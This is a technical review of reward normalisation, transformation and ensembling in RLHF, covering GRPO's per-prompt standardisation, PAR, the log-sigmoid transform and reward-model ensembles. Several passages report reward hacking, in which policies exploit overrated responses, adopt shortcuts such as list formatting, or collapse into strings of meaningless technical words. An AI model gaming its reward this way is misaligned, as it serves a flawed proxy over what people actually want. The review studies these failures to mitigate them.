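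Reward scaling may also be partly redundant, because many systems standardise the advantages as well. If every reward doubles and the value network has adjusted, the advantages and their standard deviation both double, so the standardised advantages and the policy's updates stay the same. *OpenRLHF* lists both reward normalisation and advantage normalisation among its techniques for stabilising PPO, but doesn't test either separately. *VinePPO* leaves its 0-or-1 rewards unchanged but gives the advantages zero mean and unit variance.

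The scale of the reward still matters when developers standardise advantages. In PPO for language models, they often subtract the KL penalty from the reward model's score before computing advantages. If the scores double, dividing all the advantages by a common number cannot restore the original balance between score and penalty, and neither can Adam's rescaling. Developers who change reward models therefore still need to check the KL coefficient β.

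*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that clipping had clearer effects than scaling. A tight limit on the advantages affected PPO much like a limit on the rewards, but the best limit on advantages was harder to find, so the paper recommends limiting the rewards. It recommends a loose limit because the reward model's scores did not consistently match human evaluation, which made the best limit hard to identify in a few trials. Clipping can reduce the gain from a response that the reward model overrates, but it also reduces the gain from one that really is exceptional.

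There is less evidence on centring. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work with several sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. This shows that the recipe as a whole is repeatable, but not that centring on the reference summaries was necessary for it to work.

The choice of divisor can matter a great deal. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train one reward model for users with conflicting preferences. The system infers a set of numbers describing each user from a few of that user's comparisons, and the reward model takes these numbers as an extra input. The learned rewards had very different scales for different users, and users with large rewards can dominate the training of a single policy meant to serve everyone.

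One experiment compared four options in a simulated maze, where simulated users wanted the agent to go to different places. The policy learned from a fixed dataset of movements, using rewards from the learned reward model.

| Option | Result in the maze |
|---|---|
| Leave the rewards unscaled | Reasonable, but below the best option |
| Divide by the user's mean reward | Catastrophic failure |
| Divide by the maximum reward | Reasonable, but below the best option |
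| Replace the reward with the average probability that the user prefers this state to others | Highest success rate |

Poddar and colleagues attribute the failure to heavily biased reward estimates. Dividing by the mean can also go wrong because the comparisons don't determine the rewards' offset. Suppose three states have rewards of 2, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.33, so dividing by it gives 6, 0 and −3. Another reward model might fit the comparisons equally well with every reward lower by 1, giving 1, −1 and −2. Dividing by their mean of −0.67 gives −1.5, 1.5 and 3, which makes the worst state look best. When the mean is close to zero, the division can also make the rewards very large.

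Poddar and colleagues call this option batch normalisation, but it neither subtracts the mean nor divides by a standard deviation. Its failure is therefore not evidence against ordinary standardisation, which they did not test. Dividing by the maximum also depends on the arbitrary offset, but it did about as well as the probability method on a robot-arm task whose dataset contained no poor attempts. Two household tasks needed no scaling because the robot made a single choice, taking the option with the highest reward.

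Multiplying every reward by the same number does not correct errors in their relative sizes. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same simulated label as one between 10 and 100. In the submarine game Seaquest, their reward model did not learn how much more valuable rescuing all the divers was than shooting enemies.

### When the reward model is retrained during the run

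Many robot-control algorithms learn repeatedly from stored experience. If each stored step keeps its original reward, the store soon contains rewards from several versions of the reward model. For example, the same action might earn 0.2 under an early version and 0.8 under the current one. With one copy of each in the store, the value network learns an average of 0.5, which neither version would give. Changing the normalisation statistics causes the same inconsistency.

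PEBBLE solves this by relabelling, which means recomputing the rewards of all stored steps after each update of the reward model. Cao and colleagues do the same. Ibarz and colleagues instead compute rewards afresh for each batch, which takes about as much computation in their set-up. Their policy trains on 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so it draws 800,000 steps between reward-model updates, while relabelling would cover a store of up to one million steps of the policy's own experience. Christiano and colleagues did not need relabelling because their policy-gradient algorithms learn from fresh experience and then discard it.

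Relabelling corrects the stored rewards, but the value network still reflects the old rewards until it has trained on the new ones. Ibarz and colleagues' algorithm also draws stored steps more often if the value network's last prediction error on them was large. These errors were computed with the reward model in use at the time, so after that model is updated, the algorithm may for a while draw the wrong steps too often.

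In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) extended PEBBLE so that its reward model also learns to predict what happens after each action. This lets the model learn from all the robot's experience as well as from the labelled clips. To measure how much the predicted rewards changed during training, they computed the variance of each stored step's predicted reward across successive reward-model updates. They used two simulated walking tasks, with ten runs each and simulated labels.

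With few labels, the extended version's rewards varied less from one update to the next, but with 500 or more there was little difference. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that steadier rewards partly explain why the extended version's policies did better. The table gives each policy's performance, averaged over training, as a share of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Extended version |
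|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Four-legged walker | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

The two-legged results fit this explanation, since the advantage shrinks from 0.45 to 0.12 as the difference in stability fades. On the four-legged robot, however, the advantage grows from 0.27 to 0.54. Steadier rewards can hardly explain that increase, so a more accurate reward model is the likelier cause. Variance is also an imperfect measure of harmful change, because it rises both when the reward model changes its ranking of behaviours and when all rewards shift together or grow by the same factor, which normalisation could correct.

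Another way to test whether a changing reward does harm is to freeze the reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues did this with the reward model from their best run on each of nine Atari games. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than policies trained alongside a changing reward model, and in three it did much worse because it learned behaviour that the frozen model rewarded too highly. They conclude that training the policy and reward model together is not a problem in itself. However, freezing the model also stops the new comparisons that would have corrected such errors, so the test cannot isolate the effect of a changing reward.

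Metcalf and colleagues' version of the test gave mixed results. On the two-legged walker, policies trained on a frozen reward model usually did slightly worse than policies trained jointly with the reward model. On the four-legged walker, the extended version's frozen reward model produced better policies than joint training when it had learned from more than 200 labels. With that many labels, the reward model was already good enough to use unchanged, and a steady reward may have helped.

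## What changes when rewards are normalised per prompt or passed through a curve?

Group normalisation compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary differences between prompts that remain after centring on a set of reference answers. It is part of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to solve maths problems.

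### Comparing responses to the same prompt

For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes G responses. Shao and colleagues used 64.
2. The reward model gives each response a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean m and divides by the group's standard deviation s, which gives the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.
4. Every token (a word or part of a word) in response i gets the advantage Aᵢ. A PPO-style update then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
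5. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, with a weight of 0.04. Ordinary PPO for language models subtracts it from the reward instead.

The group mean replaces PPO's value network. Shao and colleagues dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the policy and must predict a value at every token, even though the reward model usually scores only the last one.

They also point out that the method suits reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. If a reward model scores cookery answers near 8 and tax answers near −3, subtracting each group's mean removes the difference. Retraining the reward model also causes less trouble, because the algorithm computes m and s afresh for every group instead of keeping running statistics that could go out of date.

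Dividing by s, however, hides how large the differences within a group were:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.15 | 0.11 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 5.5 | 3.35 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the best response to the worst 57% of the time in the first group and 99.99% of the time in the second. GRPO still gives both groups equal weight, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores sets the average squared advantage to 1 in every group whose scores differ.

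Dividing by s also has the same effect as multiplying β by s, so the effective weight of the KL penalty differs from prompt to prompt. With β = 0.04, this weight is about 0.0045 for the first prompt and 0.13 for the second. Relative to the reward, the penalty is about 30 times weaker on the prompt where the responses hardly differ. These weights describe only one moment in training, because s changes as the policy changes.

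Training with GRPO and a learned reward model raised the accuracy of Shao and colleagues' model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These results only compare the model before and after training, so they cannot show whether dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards helped.

### The dispute over the standard deviation

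Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by s, the standard deviation of a question's rewards, gives some questions more weight than others. They study reasoning models whose reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the answers to a question is correct, s is √(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight, which they call a difficulty bias. Reinforcement learning often standardises advantages over a whole batch instead, so that all questions share one divisor.

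The table below shows the effect for eight answers to one question. The last two columns give the sum of the absolute values of the eight advantages.

| Correct answers | s | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total before dividing | Total after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

Dividing by s narrows the gap between the questions without reversing it, since the evenly split question still has the larger total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, claims that GRPO puts the most emphasis on questions that are almost decided. That is true of the single wrong answer in the second row, but not of the question's total. The effect of the division grows with group size. With one correct answer out of 64, dividing by s multiplies the advantages by 8, compared with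 2 for an even split.

Whether dividing by s, the standard deviation of a question's rewards, is a fault depends on the goal. To maximise the average share of correct answers, one should not divide, and the derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* contains no such term. With large groups, dividing by s instead maximises 2·arcsin(√p) for each question, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Under that goal, raising p from 0 to 10% counts about three times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. Someone who wants the model to learn its hardest questions might well choose this. Suppose the policy has one parameter per question, the log-odds of a correct answer. Without the division, the average update at p = 1/64 is 6% of the update at p = 1/2. Dividing by s raises this to 25%.

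*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a remedy called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by s. It also removes GRPO's division by response length. With an advantage of −1, that division makes a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens contribute −0.001 per token and one of 100 tokens contribute −0.01, so GRPO penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

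In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance about the same and made incorrect answers much shorter. Removing the division by length should shorten incorrect answers. The experiment removed the division by the standard deviation at the same time, so it gives little evidence about the effect of that change alone.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) gives correct answers a reward of 1 and deducts up to α from long ones. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer's reward is α/2 above the mean, and the standard deviation is α/√12. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of √3, or about 1.7, whatever the value of α. A small α therefore doesn't make the length penalty weak on prompts that the policy already answers correctly every time. When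 the researchers divided by the standard deviation, responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell.

### Other baselines and divisors

A leave-one-out baseline compares each response's score with the mean score of the other responses in its group. For scores of 1, 4, 7 and 10, this gives −6, −2, 2 and 6, whereas subtracting the mean of the whole group gives −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. For a group of G responses, the leave-one-out values are always G/(G − 1) times the values from subtracting the group mean. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes, the learning rate can absorb this constant factor, so the two methods are equivalent.

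REINFORCE++ takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's developers argue that optimising too hard within a single prompt encourages reward hacking, especially when the responses are similar. But with learned preference rewards, using the batch mean brings back the problem of arbitrary offsets between prompts. In a batch of cookery and tax prompts, a large enough offset in favour of cookery would give every cookery answer a positive advantage and every tax answer a negative one.

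Another option is to subtract each group's own mean and divide by a standard deviation from the whole batch. For a batch made up of the two groups of four scores above, the standard deviation of the centred scores is 2.4. The advantages are then −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 in the first group and −1.9, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.9 in the second. This keeps the difference in importance between the groups and still fixes the overall scale. With learned rewards, one should compute the standard deviation after subtracting the group means. Otherwise the offsets of 8 and −3 would make it at least 5.5, even if all the answers to each prompt were equally good.

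*Tricks or Traps?* compares these choices on automatically checked maths answers. The researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on separate sets of 5,000 easy, medium and hard problems, sampling eight responses per prompt, and tested them on six maths benchmarks. Group normalisation worked reliably under every reward setting, while batch-wide normalisation gave steadier gains when the rewards were on a larger scale. Leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy problems, where most answers in a group get the same reward.

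The paper recommends normalising rewards with the group mean and the batch-wide standard deviation. Combined with a loss averaged over tokens instead of responses, this beat both GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Because two changes were again tested together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the standard deviation. Differences between methods may also be hard to see on the models that had already been trained extensively after pre-training, since further reinforcement learning raised their accuracy by only about 2%.

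*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three methods to the standard deviation of rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. DAPO's filter would hardly ever apply to learned rewards, because two different responses almost never get exactly the same score. A developer would have to choose a minimum standard deviation and discard groups that fall below it.

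Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from answers checked as right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for learned rewards, and the objection to dividing by the standard deviation s is stronger. With eight right-or-wrong answers, s is either zero or at least 0.33, so the division can multiply the advantages by at most about 3. With learned rewards, s can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the division can greatly magnify small differences in score. Those differences may only reflect the reward model's errors, whereas a correct answer is better than a wrong one.

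Leaving out the division also causes a problem for learned rewards that it does not cause for checked answers. A checker's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but a learned reward has no natural scale, so without a divisor the size of the updates and the strength of the KL penalty would vary from one reward model to the next. The experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* could not have shown this, because they used no KL penalty. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation therefore looks like the safest choice for learned preferences, although this is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments tested it on human preferences.

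### Several rewards for one response

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for format, and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose a policy writes two responses, and each can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. The normalised advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response meets one goal in the first case and both in the second.

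Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results. The advantages become −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

All the rewards in these experiments came from rules or known answers. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, GDPO typically reached higher rewards than GRPO on both measures. GRPO without division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. On maths problems with a length limit, GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a difficult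 school competition, was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for one model and up to 2.3% higher for another. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps.

The failure on the format reward probably has to do with the sizes of the rewards. A perfect tool call can beat a bad one by 6 points, while good formatting is worth at most 1. As *Decomposer* (2026) explains, rewards that vary more dominate the sum when developers add them before normalising. Ordinary GRPO partly makes up for this, because once all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, dividing by s turns their differences in format into a full-sized training signal. The same rescaling made the length penalty harmful, so whether rescaling helps depends on how much the secondary reward should matter.

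In GDPO, developers can set each reward's influence directly by multiplying its normalised advantage by a weight, which the division within the group no longer cancels. According to the GDPO paper, weights often fail when one goal is much easier than another, because the policy mostly optimises for the easier one. The paper proposes giving the easier reward only if the response reaches a threshold on the harder one.

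*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since applied GDPO to a search agent, and *APE* (2026) has applied it to a system for improving image prompts. *APE* uses a vision-language model to score several aspects of a picture, so its rewards are closer to learned preferences than a checker's are. GDPO still divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group, so if a learned reward gives scores of 1.0 to 1.3, GDPO stretches them just as GRPO does.

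Offsets become critical when the policy maximises the lowest of several rewards instead of their sum. If one reward model happens to score every response lower than the others do, the policy depends on that model alone. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe two common remedies, subtracting the reward's minimum on each prompt and standardising the reward. They use a third:

normalised reward = r(x, y) − β · ln E[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

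where E is the average over responses from the starting model. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the result is 0.28 and −0.72. Rewards of 6 and 5 give the same result, because the formula removes any offset that depends only on the prompt. After this step, no reward model can score every response lower than another model does. The formula doesn't equalise the spread, though, so a reward model with larger differences between responses can still set the minimum more often.

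### Bending the reward

All the methods so far shift scores or multiply them by a common factor within each prompt. A nonlinear transformation treats high and low scores differently. Researchers usually use one because a reward model's highest scores are its least trustworthy.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transformation from a goal. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. With β = 1, the policy should then produce each response in proportion to its starting probability times the probability that it is good. Since the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/β), the reward u used for training must be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley–Terry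 model, this is

u(x, y) = ln σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where σ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid, and r_ref is the reference response's score.

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two responses this good, and that a reward model is unlikely to tell them apart reliably.

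Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

reward = average of σ(r − r_ref)

over one or more reference responses from the starting model. The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to what the starting model wrote. It always lies between 0 and 1. The table shows what the policy gains from the same improvement under each formula.

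| Change in r − r_ref | Gain in raw reward | Gain in log-sigmoid | Gain in sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to −4 | 4 | 3.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, raising an already good score adds almost no reward. Only the log-sigmoid gives the policy a strong reason to improve bad responses. This difference matters less at the start of training with PAR, because the policy still resembles the starting model and most differences from the reference are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

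### Why a curve changes the best policy

A linear rescaling of the reward has the same effect on the best policy as changing β. A curve changes the relative sizes of the differences between rewards, which no value of β can do. For example, if three responses have centred scores of 0, 2 and 8, the difference between the last two is three times the difference between the first two. After the log-sigmoid, the difference between the last two is less than a quarter of the difference between the first two.

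Applying a sigmoid to the rewards can also change which policy has the higher average across prompts. Suppose one policy scores 8 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest, while another scores 2 on all of them. The first has the higher average raw reward, 3 against 2, but after the sigmoid it averages 0.56 and the second averages 0.88.

Both curves, like a linear rescaling, preserve the order of the responses to a single prompt. But the curves reduce the reward the policy gains by moving towards a response that the reward model overrates, so the KL penalty can more easily limit that movement.

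A curve also needs a meaningful zero. Without one, the arbitrary offsets could place all the cookery answers on the flat part of the curve and all the tax answers on the steep part. Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on a helpfulness task. Centring alone did not change the results, as theory predicts for a KL-penalised objective, and the log-sigmoid without centring made them worse. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid of the uncentred reward did much worse than PAR. They also found that a single reference response per prompt was enough for centring.

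### Results with learned preferences

Wang and colleagues used human comparisons of a chatbot's answers, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained small reward models on half the data, then trained a language model with PPO under many KL weights. The reference score for harmlessness was that of a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses would fall below.

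At every KL divergence, the transformed reward gave higher win rates over the starting model than the raw reward did, according to both a larger reward model and a separate language model. The larger reward model could share some of the smaller one's errors because both learned from the same comparisons, but the language model did not learn from those comparisons. The transformation also substantially reduced the policy's use of two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to see a professional.

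The log-sigmoid also changes how rewards combine. Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and prefer response B 45% and 99% of the time. The raw rewards add up to 4.4 for both responses. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so training favours A by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying treats the two judgements as independent given the prompt and response. In the experiments, the transformed sum produced more responses that improved on both qualities. It also did so with best-of-n sampling, where more stable training cannot explain the benefit.

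Fu and colleagues compared more transformations, using PPO on a 2-billion-parameter model and a reward model that matched about 70% of held-out preferences. The table shows results after one pass through roughly 33,000 training examples. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for length. The score is out of 10 and comes from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. A language model judged the responses for both measures.

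| Reward used for training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Standardised with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

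Win rates near zero mean that training ruined the model. One policy answered a request for presentation slides with meaningless strings of impressive technical words. Clipping may have failed because its limit follows the running mean, and so rises with the policy's scores. PAR instead compares every response with fixed reference responses.

Minimum–maximum rescaling performed well without a curve, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the scale of the reward. These runs used a very weak KL penalty (a weight of 0.005). Rescaling scores that span 10 points to between 0 and 1 makes the penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 without transforming the reward, and the win rate improved. A fairer comparison would tune the weight for each method, as Wang and colleagues in effect did by comparing policies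 at equal KL divergence. But the curve seems to matter in longer runs. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

The reward model's predicted probability that a response beats the reference roughly matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a centred score of 1.4. Above that, higher scores no longer reliably meant better responses. This helps to explain why a ceiling is useful, since PAR gives the policy little reason to raise the score much further.

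Fu and colleagues also attribute the benefit to easier training of the value network, which has trouble learning from large, variable rewards. They prove that the variance of the long-run reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A single final score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, which is a simpler and better explanation.

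Further experiments used human comparisons and four base models. With PPO, training on the raw reward caused reward hacking in three of the models, and the win rate then collapsed in two of these. PAR avoided this. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, was stable with or without PAR. Two of the researchers also judged 200 responses from PAR policies and preferred them to the starting model's in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. PAR did little to raise the best win rate reached during a run. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which makes the exact stopping point less important.

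PAR made less difference under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward, at 84% against 81% with PAR. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because GRPO has no value network for PAR to stabilise.

Group normalisation may be another reason, because it stretches the scores after the sigmoid compresses them. Four responses with centred scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 have sigmoid rewards of 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The best response's advantage would be 1.34 without the sigmoid, but reward differences of less than 0.02 still produce a full-sized update. A batch-wide standard deviation would keep this group's advantages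 small if other groups in the batch had larger differences.

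## How is an ensemble built, and how are its scores combined?

Unlike normalisation, a reward-model ensemble can change which response to a prompt ranks highest. This helps only where its individual reward models make different mistakes.

### Where the members' differences come from

Most reward-model ensembles follow a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained each network on the full dataset, with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so networks with different starting weights usually reach different solutions. They recommended five networks as a default, and Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. each use five reward models.

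Christiano and colleagues also vary the data by training each member on comparisons drawn at random, with replacement, from those collected so far. Some comparisons therefore appear several times and others not at all. With N draws from N comparisons, the chance that a given comparison appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% when N is large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this kind of resampling made their ensembles worse, and note that it leaves each network with only 63% of the distinct examples. Coste and colleagues train every member on all the data because less data led to higher validation loss.

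Resampling can make members disagree about a mislabelled comparison when different random seeds alone might not. Suppose a labeller clicked the wrong answer in the only comparison on some subject. If every member trains on the full data, they all learn from the mistake and may agree on a wrong score. With resampling, each member has a 37% chance of never seeing that comparison, so the chance that all five learn from it is only about 10% (0.63⁵). However, resampling makes members less accurate, especially when comparisons are scarce, which is also when a single wrong label matters most.

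Using different random seeds does not make ensemble members differ if training has only one best solution. For example, when only a linear output layer is trained on top of a fixed network, with suitable regularisation, every start leads to the same weights. The spread is then zero, however little data there is. In *RewardUQ*, a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) train small output networks on a shared language model. They penalise the distance between each member's weights and its own random starting weights, which stops the members from becoming too similar.

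Ensemble members built from language models usually share their pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Coste and colleagues start all five members from the same pretrained model, so only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data differ. To test whether this is enough variation, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They changed only the random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining text each model saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

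The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But they often disagreed about which output was best. Given 16 summaries of the same text, two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same best summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time. For a chatbot's answers, the figures were 55% and 44%.

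Models with the same pretraining also overrate some of the same outputs. When one of the largest reward models was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, its average score was 2.2 higher for the chosen summaries than for a random one. The average rise was 2.0 under other reward models with the same pretraining and 1.7 under those with different pretraining. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss some of the disagreement that varying the pretraining would reveal. However, varying the pretraining requires several pretraining runs, whereas Coste and colleagues' method needs only extra fine-tuning runs.

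### What the spread measures

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give every member equal weight and average their predicted probabilities. When the thing to predict is a number, each network outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and the variance of the combined prediction is

average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The average of the σᵢ² is the networks' estimate of the noise in the data, and the variance of the μᵢ measures how much their predictions differ. In a test with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, networks that learned to predict a variance as well as a mean gave better uncertainty estimates than those taken from the spread of networks that predicted only a single number.

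Reward models normally output a single number, so an ensemble of them measures only the disagreement between its members. This limitation is less serious because, as *RewardUQ* explains, the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for the randomness in people's choices, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

The spread is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the result depends on randomness in training, whereas epistemic uncertainty covers every reward function that fits the comparisons, including ones that this network and training method would almost never produce. Christiano and colleagues call the variance across members a "crude approximation".

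The spread of an ensemble's scores is least reliable as a measure of uncertainty far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training examples, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five members have learned to reward length and add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points per extra 100 words. For an answer with 1,000 extra words, they add 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The spread would be just as small if people found the answer far too long.

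### Aligning the offsets

Members can also appear to disagree when they do not, because each member's scores for the same prompt may include a different arbitrary offset. The table below shows three members' scores for three responses to one prompt.

| Member | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
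| Standard deviation after subtracting each member's score for B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three members put A 1 point above B, yet A's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5. They disagree only about C, which they place 1, 0 and 2 points above B, but its raw scores have the smallest spread. A and C have the same average, so a rule that penalises spread would choose C. For every response, the lowest score comes from member 3 and the median from member 1, so taking the lowest or the median score would in effect use a single reward model, which could be a different one on another prompt.

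The offsets also distort confidence limits. *RewardUQ* calculates limits for a predicted preference from each response's mean score plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With the raw scores above and a multiple of 2, the limits on the probability that a person prefers A to B are almost 0 and almost 100%, although every member predicts 73%. Measuring disagreement on predicted preferences avoids the problem, because these do not depend on the offsets. However, training a policy usually requires a score for each response.

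Christiano and colleagues normalise each member separately and then average the results. This works for their tasks because all clips have the same length, so each member has only one free constant. Normalising also gives the members equal influence, whereas without it, a member whose scores vary three times as much as the others' would count three times as much in the average.

Averaging the members' normalised scores reduces their spread, because differences between members partly cancel. If five members' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, their average has a standard deviation of √[(1 + 4 × 0.6)/5] = 0.82. Developers who want a fixed reward scale therefore have to normalise the average again.

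For language models, subtracting one mean per member is not enough, because a member's offset can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one member scores cookery answers near 8 and tax answers near −3, and another does the reverse. Over equal numbers of both, the two members have the same mean and about the same standard deviation, so normalising barely changes the gap between them on each prompt, relative to their standard deviations. One could instead subtract each member's average score for several responses to the same prompt, or its score for a reference response. This has to happen before the scores are combined. Group normalisation of the combined reward is too late, because the combination rule has already taken the lowest score or computed the spread between members.

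Eisenstein and colleagues instead align the offsets while the reward models train, by adding a penalty of 0.01 times (r₁ + r₂)², the squared sum of a pair's scores. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign, but it needs a minus because training maximises the objective.) In the example, the preference loss for A and B is 0.31 for every member if people prefer A. The added penalty is 0.01 for member 1, 0.81 for member 2 and 0.25 for member 3. The penalty falls to zero for any member whose scores shift to 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If all the members shift this way, the difference of 1 remains and the false disagreement disappears.

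Penalising the sum of the two scores limits offsets without penalising the difference between the scores, which the comparisons are supposed to determine. Ibarz and colleagues' penalty on the square of each reward also limits offsets, but it shrinks that difference too, because r₁² + r₂² = ½[(r₁ + r₂)² + (r₁ − r₂)²].

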